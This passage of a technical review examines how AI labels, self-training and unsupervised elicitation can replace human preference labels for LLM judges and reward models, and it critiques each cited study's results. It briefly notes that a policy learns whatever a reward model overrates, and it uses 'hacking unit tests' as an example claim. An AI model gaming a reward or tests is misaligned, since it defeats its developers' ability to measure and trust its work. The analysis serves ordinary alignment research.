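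In experiments, Dorner and colleagues mostly found smaller gains than the limit allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the factor exceeded two only when the strongest judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the evaluated model, so it still applies to better judges if the evaluated models improve as well.

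A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates can save more human labels. If it makes a fifth as many mistakes, the limit on the savings rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10. This could happen on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

The last assumption often fails in comparisons between two policies, where a policy's score is its win rate. If the policies are evenly matched, any useful judge agrees with people more often than either policy wins. The savings can then exceed a factor of two, but only if the judge agrees with people more than 85% of the time, which is often more than people agree with one another.

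The limit also applies only to unbiased estimates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept some bias to lower the variance. They use the human labels to find a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then look for the best fit within those ranges. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

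All of this concerns evaluation, which estimates a single average. A reward model has to predict preferences for many prompts and answers from their content, which the theorem does not account for. Training can tolerate some distortion that would spoil an estimate, such as shrunken reward differences, as long as the better answer still scores higher. But a bias that hardly changes the average can do more harm in training, because the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. The theorem therefore does not limit how many human labels AI labels can save in training.

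### Correcting preference training

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same correction to the training loss. Their debiased version of DPO computes the usual loss on AI labels, then uses the pairs with both kinds of label to estimate how far that loss is off:

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum \ell(\pi;\hat z_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum w_j\big[\ell(\pi;\hat z_j) - \ell(\pi;z_j)\big]$$

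Here ℓ is the DPO loss on one pair. The weight w_j matters when one model wrote the human-labeled answers and another wrote the AI-labeled ones. It gives more influence to pairs that the second model would have been likely to write.

Where the person and the AI labeler agree, the bracket is zero. Where they disagree, it equals the margin by which the policy favors the person's choice, so a wider margin lowers the loss. In ordinary DPO, widening the margin lowers the loss less and less as the margin grows, but here it lowers the loss at a constant rate. A policy flexible enough to memorize these pairs could therefore lower the loss without limit. The theoretical guarantees exclude this by assuming bounded rewards and a policy of limited complexity. They also assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the human-labeled data cover the kinds of answers in the AI-labeled data.

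Under these assumptions, the part of the error bound that comes from having few human labels shrinks with the square root of the disagreement rate. At 25% disagreement, that part halves, which would otherwise take four times as many human labels. Because this is an upper bound with unspecified constants, it doesn't show that the method needs only a quarter as many human labels.

In most of the experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated an AI labeler by flipping 40% of the labels at random, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. They compared their method with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on all the true labels. The table gives win rates at the lowest randomness setting they report for each task. The last column gives the share of the win-rate gap between the two DPO baselines that their method closed.

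| Task | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all true labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak AI model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

It is unclear how much the AI labels contributed to these results. Flipping 40% of labels at random adds noise but not bias, and it takes 25 of these noisy labels to match one clean one. Of every 100 pairs, 20 had true labels, and the other 80 carried about as much information as three more true labels. The correction also adds noise. At the start of training, its variance is 0.40 per pair, compared with 0.25 for a human label used directly. DPO on only the 20% of pairs with true labels might therefore have done as well or better, but Xia and colleagues do not report that comparison.

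The experiment in the last row is more realistic because a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, made the AI labels, and its errors need not be random. However, a larger Qwen model stood in for the human labelers and also judged the results. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The correction still helped, though it closed less of the gap than in the other experiments.

Xia and colleagues also propose a method that does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model and has stronger theoretical guarantees. It estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to those of the original model, and generates new answers throughout training. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%. A simpler existing method without bias correction reached 73.1%, and training on all the true labels reached 85.3%. Language models supplied the "human" labels in these experiments too.

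### When a judge's bias cannot be identified

Some developers try to remove a judge's bias without human labels by adding a term for length or formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons alone cannot determine the size of that term. In their model, the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$\sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + c\,(x_A - x_B) + \kappa\big)$$

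where θ now stands for an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the bias toward elaboration, and κ is the bias toward whichever answer comes first.

Suppose A is elaborate with quality 1, B is terse with quality 1.5, and c, the judge's bias toward elaborate answers, is 1. Ignoring position, A leads by 0.5. A would also lead by 0.5 if its quality were 2 and the judge had no bias. More generally, adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from c leaves every prediction unchanged. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, Xu and colleagues found that every value of c fitted equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons did not help. Showing the same pair in both orders does, however, reveal position bias.

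Statistical software will still return an estimate of c, because the usual method adds a prior assumption that quality is unrelated to elaboration. The correction helps when that is roughly true. If better answers also tend to be more elaborate, it removes real quality along with the bias. It improved rankings on LLMBar, which includes pairs designed so that the worse answer looks more appealing, but harmed them on the SummEval and Nectar datasets. With a simulated judge that had no bias, the correction lowered the share of the best answers found from 86% to 79%.

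The same ambiguity arises when a reward model is trained only on AI labels. The model can learn which responses the labeler prefers, but the labels alone don't show whether those preferences reflect quality or the labeler's biases.

One of the two solutions Xu and colleagues propose is to collect trusted labels for a few answers and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with those labels. When at least ten answers had trusted labels, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 decisions, although the sample cannot rule out an error rate of up to 6%.

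The other is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content and estimate c from its preference between them. This needs no human labels, because the two versions are equal in quality by design. But if people also prefer the elaborate version, part of the estimate is a real preference that the judge shares with them, and only human labels can show how large that part is.

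## How far can a reward model teach itself from unlabeled pairs?

He et al. trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a sixteenth of a preference dataset and used self-training to have it label much of the rest. It scored within about two points of the same model trained on every label. Self-training reduced the number of labels needed roughly fivefold rather than sixteenfold, because a model trained on a quarter of the labels without it did almost as well as the self-trained model. Most of the dataset's labels came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

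Semi-supervised reward modeling (SSRM) adapts an idea from robot control, where SURF (2021) combined pseudo-labels with data augmentation to learn reward functions from fewer comparisons.

### How SSRM works

The reward model in SSRM is a language model that reads a prompt with two answers and outputs "A" or "B". Its confidence is the probability it assigns to the letter it picks. The answers appear in random order so that the model doesn't learn to favor a position.

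He et al. train a model on the labeled pairs, use it to label the unlabeled pairs, and keep the labels to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.8. They then restart from the original language model and train it for one pass on the labeled pairs plus the newly labeled pairs they kept. In the next round, they discard the old pseudo-labels and use the new model to relabel the whole unlabeled pool.

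From a pool of about 656,000 unlabeled pairs, Llama 3 8B kept 51,000 in the first round, 247,000 in the second and 308,000 in the third. Across all stages it trained on about 780,000 pairs, slightly more than the 700,000 in a single run on the full dataset, so the method needs fewer labels but no less computing.

### Why the model has to leave out some of its own labels

Let p be the model's probability that answer A is better, and q the probability that the label gives to A. The slope of the training loss with respect to the reward difference is

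$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial (r_A - r_B)} = p - q$$

If the model's own probability is the label, then q = p, the slope is zero, and the model learns nothing. SSRM rounds its labels to 0 or 1, so a pair at 0.6 has a slope of size 0.4, but it pushes the model only toward the answer it already favors. A model that fit all of these labels perfectly would pick the same answers as its predecessor across the whole pool, including the wrong ones. This argument is approximate, because real training never fits the labels perfectly and can correct some mistakes. He et al. do not report a run without the threshold.

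If a model labels only the pairs where its confidence passes a threshold, retraining on them can change its picks on the rest. Suppose the human-labeled pairs teach a model to reject answers that contradict themselves. The model then confidently labels some medical pairs in which the self-contradictory answers also tend to get doses wrong. After retraining on those pairs, it may learn to count wrong doses against an answer, and can then judge medical answers that contain no contradiction.

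Restarting from the original language model also matters, because a pair that the current reward model already gets right with probability 0.9 would barely change that model. The original model gives the same pair close to even odds, so it can learn much more from the label.

The same process can spread mistakes. If a model learns from the labeled pairs that longer answers win, it will be most confident where the lengths differ most. Retraining on those pairs strengthens the preference for length and adds a preference for features that often accompany it, such as bullet points. The new model is then confident about more pairs of this kind. In Llama's third round, pseudo-labels outnumbered the original labels seven to one. If a tenth of them had wrongly favored the longer answer, about 31,000 pairs would have contained the same mistake, compared with 43,750 original labels on all subjects.

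He and colleagues acknowledge that a weak starting model can pass on its errors, but say that the threshold substantially reduces the problem. The threshold filters out mistakes the model is unsure about, but not the ones it makes confidently. Because the pool is relabeled in every round, the model can reverse an earlier choice, but only if the other training pairs contain evidence against it.

They also checked whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. After training on a quarter of the labels, the smaller Gemma 2B was underconfident, giving the correct answer a probability near 0.5 on most of the remaining pairs. After three rounds of self-training, its probabilities were higher and closer to its actual accuracy, so on average self-training did not just make the model surer of its errors. The model could still be confidently wrong on some types of prompt, which an average over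 the whole pool might not show.

### Results on RewardBench

He and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Picking at random would score about 50% in every category.

| Model and training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 44.69 | 53.29 | 59.15 | 50.82 | 51.99 |
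| 1/16 of the labels | 96.09 | 40.79 | 62.37 | 76.11 | 68.83 |
| Self-training, round 1 | 97.77 | 52.85 | 74.04 | 91.25 | 78.98 |
| Self-training, round 2 | 96.65 | 64.04 | 83.42 | 87.03 | 82.78 |
| Self-training, round 3 | 98.32 | 59.21 | 85.68 | 93.57 | 84.19 |
| All labels | 98.60 | 65.35 | 88.81 | 92.07 | 86.21 |
| Gemma 2B, before training | 52.51 | 50.00 | 42.36 | 48.50 | 48.34 |
| 1/4 of the labels | 90.78 | 35.96 | 31.38 | 51.61 | 52.44 |
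| Self-training, round 1 | 95.25 | 37.06 | 47.70 | 41.37 | 55.34 |
| Self-training, round 2 | 94.41 | 37.06 | 49.39 | 68.10 | 62.24 |
| Self-training, round 3 | 94.41 | 35.65 | 53.79 | 66.33 | 62.54 |
| All labels | 94.97 | 37.50 | 61.76 | 68.81 | 65.76 |

Self-training recovered 88% of the gap for Llama and 76% for Gemma. Chat was nearly solved before self-training, so most of the improvement came from the other categories.

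Gemma's score on Chat Hard fell from 50% to 36% while it trained on true labels, and training on all of them raised it only to 37.5%. According to He and colleagues, Chat tends to reward long answers and Chat Hard short ones, and a small model struggles to learn both. Llama's score on Chat Hard also fell at first, then recovered during self-training.

Some of the changes are hard to explain. With a quarter of the labels, Gemma picked the wrong answer on 69% of the safety pairs, yet labeling its own data made it better. Its reasoning score fell by 10 points in the first round and rose by 27 in the second. He et al. report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much these scores would vary between runs.

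The self-trained reward model also produced a better policy. Two versions of Gemma, one with self-training and one without, labeled the same pairs, and each set of labels was used to train an untuned Gemma 2B with DPO. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 rated the policy trained on the self-trained model's labels 2.29 out of 10 and the other policy 1.76, compared with 1.41 before DPO. No policy was trained with the all-labels reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap in policy quality self-training closed.

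### How many labels did SSRM save?

An appendix to the paper gives one more point on Llama's learning curve. With a quarter of the labels and no self-training, the average was 83.72, only 0.47 points below self-training with a sixteenth. Accuracy rose by 15 points between a sixteenth and a quarter, and by 2.5 between a quarter and the whole. If the last part of the curve rises steadily with each doubling, by 1.245 points, then the number of labels equivalent to self-training is

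$$N_{\text{eq}} = 175{,}000 \times 2^{0.47/1.245} \approx 227{,}000, \qquad \frac{N_{\text{eq}}}{43{,}750} \approx 5.2$$

The ratio could be from about 4 to 11 given the margin of error of 1.3 points on RewardBench, even if the curve is exact. Self-training closed 88% of the accuracy gap while replacing about 28% of the missing labels.

Starting Llama with a sixteenth of the labels rather than a quarter makes the method's effect easier to see, but He and colleagues therefore measured how many labels it saved at a point where labels were unusually valuable. A developer who already had 175,000 labels could gain at most 2.5 points by matching the performance of the full dataset.

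For Gemma, the ratio must be below 4, because it started with a quarter of the labels and did not reach the all-labels score. In a separate experiment with one round of self-training, Gemma needed half the labels to nearly match full supervision. He et al. do not show how well Gemma would have done with half the labels and no self-training, so self-training may have contributed little.

### Whose labels were they?

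SSRM's introduction describes the problem as the cost of human annotation, but people supplied only about a third of the experiment's labels. He et al. took their mixture of eight datasets from *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to open-source preference training that lists the labels' sources.

| Dataset | Pairs | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | GPT-4 |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | GPT-4, pairing correct with incorrect reasoning |
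| HH-RLHF | 115,396 | Crowdworkers |
| SHP | 93,301 | Votes by Reddit users |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | Human ratings of five qualities |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | Human annotators |
| Distilabel-Capybara | 14,811 | GPT-4 |
| Distilabel-Orca | 6,926 | GPT-4 |

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the same counts and specifies that the HH-RLHF pairs come from that dataset's helpfulness portion. The counts total 796,000, but He and colleagues report 700,000, so the proportions in their data may differ slightly. If the sixteenth they used as labeled data was a random sample, about 15,000 of its 43,750 labels came from people, including Reddit voters.

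GPT-4's preferences probably follow more regular patterns than those of many crowdworkers, so a small sample may be enough to learn them. The experiment shows that a reward model can fill in missing labels in a mostly AI-labeled dataset, but not that the same share of purely human labels would be enough.

The run with "0" labels has a similar problem. It used no new labels, but it started from PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model for comparing answers that had already been trained on labeled pairs. PairRM averaged 58% before self-training, including 90% on Chat. Three rounds on unlabeled pairs raised its average to 70%. All of the net gain came from safety, which rose from 40% to 89%, while Chat Hard fell from 53% to 43%.

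### Self-Evolved Reward Learning

In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested self-training on one dataset at a time, including two with labels from hired annotators. Their reward model scored each answer separately from 0 to 1. At first, they kept pairs in which one answer scored above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few pairs met this rule, they switched to pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.3, even if both scores were high or both were low. Training stopped when too few pairs met either rule.

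The 0.55 threshold is much looser than SSRM's. In the Bradley-Terry formula, scores of 0.55 and 0.45 correspond to a probability of about 0.6 that the first answer is better, although Huang and colleagues train with a different loss. They chose the thresholds by comparing several values, which also takes labeled pairs, and they don't say whether those pairs were part of the 15% that the method is supposed to need.

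The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from each dataset.

| Dataset | Model | 15% of labels | With self-training | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3 8B | 56.9% | 68.6% | 70.5% |
| | Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 68.1% | 68.0% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 59.5% | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Llama 3 8B | 58.0% | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| | Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 63.2% | 69.2% | 71.3% |
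| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | 62.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| | Mistral 7B | 61.4% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 66.5% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Stack Overflow | Llama 3 8B | 69.0% | 70.8% | 69.0% |
| | Mistral 7B | 68.8% | 70.1% | 70.4% |
| | Llama 2 13B | 65.1% | 69.2% | 68.7% |

On average, self-training added 7.9 points and scored 0.3 points below training on all labels. It scored higher in five of the twelve comparisons. On Stack Overflow, which has millions of pairs, Llama 3 8B did as well with 15% of the labels as with all of them, so self-training had no gap to close.

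These results are more relevant to human labels than SSRM's, but the 15% understates how many labels were used. Before training any reward model, Huang and colleagues fine-tune the language model on the preferred answers from 30% of each dataset, and identifying those answers requires labels. The 15% is a share of the 65% of the data they reserve for reward modeling, or about 10% of the whole. In total, the self-trained model relied on labels for about 40% of the pairs, compared with 95% for the all-labels model.

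The gap that self-training closed also looks too large to come from a shortage of labels alone. On Reddit summaries, Llama 3 8B gained 10.6 points when trained on all the labels instead of 15% of them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the source of this dataset, found a gain of 1.1 points per doubling, which would predict a gain of about 3 points. The 15% models may also have been undertrained, in which case some of the benefit of self-training came from extra training steps. Training longer on the original 15% would test this, but Huang and colleagues do not report such a run.

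The paper's cost comparison gives another reason to doubt how much the human labels contributed. On HH-RLHF, replacing the human labels on the starting 15% of pairs with GPT-4o labels lowered the final accuracy only from 68.6% to 67.6%, and cut the estimated labeling cost from 10 cents to 0.2 cents per pair.

Most of the improvement came early. The first round added 4.5 points on average, while the second added the least and in one case lowered accuracy. Huang and colleagues attribute the weak second round to repeating easy examples, and report further gains in the third round after switching to the rule based on score differences. Unlike SSRM, their method carries pseudo-labels over from the previous round, so an early mistake can stay in the training data after the model has improved.

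They also offer a proof that accuracy can never fall from one round to the next. It assumes the model is right more than half the time, both overall and on the pairs it keeps. This assumption isn't enough, because a model with 70% accuracy can get worse if it trains on labels with 60% accuracy. Accuracy also fell in their own experiment, which contradicts the result.

The policies trained with these reward models were hard to tell apart. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, Llama's self-trained version won 96 comparisons against the all-labels version, lost 114 and tied 110. Mistral's won 61, lost 45 and tied 214. Neither difference is statistically significant, but that doesn't show the policies are equally good. On RewardBench, Mistral's self-trained reward model has a published average of 72.0, compared with 66.8 for the all-labels model. That lead is unreliable, because the four category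 scores average 67.3 for the self-trained model and 67.7 for the all-labels model.

Tao, Du and Li (2025) used a version of the method as a baseline in *Limited Preference Data?*, starting with only 1,000 labeled pairs. They generated new answers, had the reward model rank them, and retrained it on the results. They then measured how well it chose the best of 16 answers, as scored by a stronger reward model. With eight times the original data, the score rose from 1.49 to 1.63 on HH-RLHF and from 0.69 to 0.75 on summaries. When a well-trained outside reward model supplied the labels instead, the scores reached 1.93 and 1.23. Self-labeling therefore produced about a third of the gain from outside labels on HH-RLHF and a ninth on summaries. Tao and colleagues mention no confidence filter for this baseline, so it may be a weaker version of the method. The result still suggests that 1,000 labels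 are too few for a reward model to improve much from its own labels.

### Labeling single answers

SSRM needs two answers to each prompt, but developers often have large collections of single answers, such as instruction-tuning examples. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, propose using these too. From a small set of labeled pairs, they estimate the reward threshold that best separates winning from losing answers. They treat single answers above it as pseudo-winners and the rest as pseudo-losers. The training loss relies on the labeled pairs at first and gradually shifts toward the pseudo-labels.

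In one study, Mistral 7B trained with 1% of UltraFeedback's labels consistently outperformed strong baselines that used 10%. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so the saving is in AI labels rather than human ones.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which a threshold separates every winning answer in the labeled data from every losing one. The conditions are demanding. If both groups have the same spread σ, the average rewards must differ by

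$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2n/\alpha)}$$

where n is the number of labeled pairs and α the accepted chance of failure. For 600 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 9σ. Rewards for good and bad answers usually overlap far more than that. In practice, Lee and colleagues choose the threshold with the lowest estimated error rate and accept some wrong labels.

Using a single threshold is also a problem because preference training compares answers to the same prompt. It doesn't determine whether a reward of 2 on one prompt is better than a reward of 1 on another, so an answer may score above the threshold because its prompt is easy. *PerSPL* addresses this for user-specific reward models by subtracting each pair's average score from both scores, which makes scores more comparable across prompts.

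### Hand-written rules

Simple rules can also label pairs cheaply. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) used rules that favor longer answers, less varied vocabulary, more numbers or a more positive tone. A statistical model combined the rules' votes into one label and a confidence score for each pair. This approach is known as weak supervision.

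On HH-RLHF, the combined rules matched the human label only 53% of the time. For one question about the year Nebraska joined the union, the rules ranked "What year?" above the correct answer, 1867. On a cleaned-up version of UltraFeedback, the rules matched the labels derived from GPT-4's ratings 64% of the time.

| Dataset | Labeled pairs | Labels alone (F1) | Best result with rules (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
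| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | No gain |
| | 7,236 | 56.1 | No gain |
| | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 |
| | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| | 1,146 | 65.1 | Over 68 |

F1 measures classification accuracy. The gains shrank as the number of original labels grew, and even the small ones are probably overstated, because Hauptvogel and colleagues chose the best number of added labels using the same test data they used to measure the gains.

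The formula for random errors explains much of the failure on HH-RLHF. At 53% accuracy, about 280 rule-based labels are equivalent to one clean label, so the 130,000 pairs left over in the largest experiment were equivalent to fewer than 500 clean ones. The errors are also systematic, because a rule that favors longer responses makes the same mistake every time. On the original version of UltraFeedback, adding about 1,900 confident rule-based labels to 2,419 original ones raised F1 by about 2 points, while adding 21,242 lowered it by about 2.

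### Synthesizing pairs inside the model

Tao and colleagues' own method creates new training pairs without writing or labeling any text. It uses embeddings, the long lists of numbers with which a language model internally represents each answer. Tao and colleagues train a small network to compress these embeddings to 16 numbers and reconstruct them. Adding a little random noise to the compressed version of a preferred answer and reconstructing it gives the embedding of a slightly different, imaginary answer. They do the same with rejected answers and assume that each variant remains preferred or rejected, like its original. They then train a small reward model on both the real and imaginary pairs.

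Starting with 1,000 labeled pairs, generating enough data to make the set eight times as large raised the score from 1.43 to 2.20 on HH-RLHF and from 0.78 to 1.48 on summaries. Newly written answers with outside labels scored lower, at 1.93 and 1.23, and took 3.6 hours to generate instead of 0.2. The method depends on where the noise is added. Adding it directly to the embeddings hardly helped, and sampling embeddings from a simple normal distribution reduced the HH-RLHF score to 0.94.

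The imaginary pairs teach the reward model that answers with similar embeddings should receive similar rewards, which keeps it from overfitting to 1,000 examples, but they add no new judgments or topics. The similarity assumption can fail when the two original answers are nearly equal in quality, because the noise may then reverse their order. Tao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the order very probably stays the same if the original reward difference is large enough compared with the errors from noise and reconstruction.

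The synthetic data appears to replace a modest number of labels. With 100 labeled pairs, it raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, still well below the 1.43 from 1,000 labels alone. If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the labels between those points, reaching 0.93 with labels alone would take about 215, roughly twice as many. A reward model scored these results too, so they measure agreement with that model's scores, which may differ from people's preferences.

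## Can a reward model be trained without any preference labels?

Self-training needs either some labeled pairs to start from or a reward model already trained on labeled pairs. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses neither. A pretrained model labels the pairs using concepts it learned in pretraining, such as helpfulness, and a reward model is then trained on those labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 unlabeled pairs, the resulting reward model scored higher on RewardBench than one trained on 512 human labels, but lower than one trained on 5,000 human labels.

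### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

The method is called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. It treats each pair as two claims, "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" and the reverse, and looks for a set of true-or-false labels in which every label is easy to predict from the others. For a dataset D, this mutual predictability is

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big)$$

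where x is a claim and y its label. To compute each term, Wen et al. put the other labeled claims into the prompt as examples and read off the probability that the model assigns to the remaining label.

Labeling every claim "true" would also be very predictable. The score therefore subtracts a count of contradictions, I(D), such as A being better than B while B is better than A:

$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D)$$

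The weight α is 50 by default.

Wen et al. illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labelings. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the score works.

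| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.30 | −240.8 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third labeling scores worst because no familiar idea of harmlessness favors both honesty and hacking unit tests. The second is the exact reverse of the first and just as coherent, but it scores lower than the first only because the model associates the word "harmless" with honesty and correct code.

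In the last row, the penalty is too small to rule out calling everything true. (I(D) is 4 because the formula counts each contradictory pair in both directions.) Wen et al. ran into this problem as well. Maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

1. Give random labels to about eight claims.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most probable, given the current labels.
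3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent ways of labeling both claims and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, sometimes returning to claims that already have labels.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, starting with only wrong labels moderately lowered the final accuracy.

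### Results on Alpaca and with Claude

Alpaca contains pairs of answers to user requests, which people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wen et al. trained Llama 3.1 70B on 2,048 examples, separately for each of three label sources, and tested it against the majority vote of four people. Accuracy was 68.0% with ICM labels, 65.5% with one human label per example and 65.2% with GPT-4o labels.

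ICM's lead over human labels is small. Accuracy varied by only 0.6 or 0.7 points between training runs, but the test had only 933 examples, so each result has a margin of error of about 3 points. The uncertainty in the difference is probably smaller, since all the models were tested on the same examples. Single human labels are also noisier than the majority votes used for testing. On TruthfulQA and a set of math solutions, where ICM was compared with correct labels, it scored about one point lower.

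ICM labels were more useful than their accuracy suggests. When Wen et al. replaced them with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, the model did substantially worse. They suspect that the ICM labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. This test put the labeled examples in a prompt, which has room for about 160 Alpaca examples. Random errors therefore had less chance to average out than in a large training set.

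In the experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, the examples were too long to fit in one prompt, so Wen et al. split the data into parts. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on the labels for all but one part, then used it to relabel the part left out. They labeled 5,000 pairs this way, without human labels, and trained a reward model on them. They trained a second reward model on production-quality human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning.

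The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety prompts and worse on math and code. It also learned faster, 2.5 times as fast on chat.

Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored these answers, not people, so the experiment shows only that the two assistants were equally good as measured by that model. If the scoring model favors the same kinds of answers as the pretrained Claude model that supplied the labels, the unsupervised assistant has an advantage that it might not have with human judges.

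On RewardBench, 5,000 ICM labels with Claude 4 Sonnet beat 512 human labels by 6% but fell short of 5,000 human labels, so they replaced roughly between 512 and 5,000 human labels. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM slightly outperformed 5,000 human labels. Sonnet gained more from human labels on two difficult parts of the test, where it reached 66% while most of the other reward models were close to chance.

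Wen et al. still expect ICM to beat human labels once models are broadly superhuman. They point to the task of guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, where ICM reached 80% accuracy and people reached about 60%. But that task has a right answer that doesn't depend on what the labelers think. With preferences, people's judgments are the right answer, so the most a model can do is predict them accurately. It might predict the majority's preference better than one annotator does.

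### Simpler methods do nearly as well

The results were close enough to full supervision that Wen et al. at first suspected a mistake. They reran the experiments with the labels removed from the data files, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, analyzed the method in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* and found that much of the improvement came from giving the model any examples at all.

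Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a point of using correct labels. Even with random labels, the examples show the model what kind of question it is answering and in what format. Part of the original gap may also have come from a stray space at the end of the prompt, which made Llama predict a number instead of "True" or "False".

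A simple method closed 83% to 100% of the gap. It labels some examples, removes contradictions, and uses those labels as examples for the next round, without ever calculating mutual predictability. It also needs much less compute. ICM has to re-evaluate the existing labels whenever it considers a new one, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the dataset size. ICM took hours on four high-end GPUs to label 256 examples, while the simple method labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

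Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's Alpaca result with the published code, although they confirmed their settings with the original researchers. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished with 256 examples. Without human labels, a developer wouldn't know when to stop the search.

They also found that the comparison with correct labels depends on how many labels there are. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, accuracy with correct labels rose by about 10 points. The simple methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this size. Matching 2,000 human labels is easier than it sounds if those labels mainly bring out abilities the model already has. A developer with 30,000 labels would have lost substantial accuracy by discarding them.

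### Preferences that nobody has stated

Wen et al. designed one task to make their method, ICM, fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

Llama has certainly learned the concept of the sun, and it could have picked the right poems if the prompt had asked for them. But it had no indication that this person likes poems about the sun. ICM recovers concepts that the model has already learned and that the prompt points to, so it cannot discover a preference that nobody has stated, however many unlabeled poems it is given.

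A small number of human labels could reveal that preference. Suppose it is one of a million equally plausible rules, and each rule chooses between any two poems independently of the other rules. Each correct label then eliminates about half of the remaining rules, so about 20 labels are enough to find the right one. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, each carries only 0.19 bits of information, and the minimum rises to about 106 labels. Training a reward model would take more, but labels are clearly informative when the model has no other way to learn what someone wants.

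Many preferences are easier to state than to label. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, name a group in the prompt, such as the people of a country or supporters of a political party, and use ICM to infer its answers to a set of questions. They then use those answers as examples when asking about new questions. With Llama 3.1 70B, this worked as well as using the group's real answers:

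| Task | ICM labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers by country | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Survey answers by US political affiliation | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Choosing the answer that suits a type of user | 78.7% | 79.2% |

The last task uses preference pairs for users who want, for example, short, factual answers or an empathetic conversation. As in the original ICM experiments, labels that were equally accurate but less coherent performed worse, by about eight points on the two surveys.

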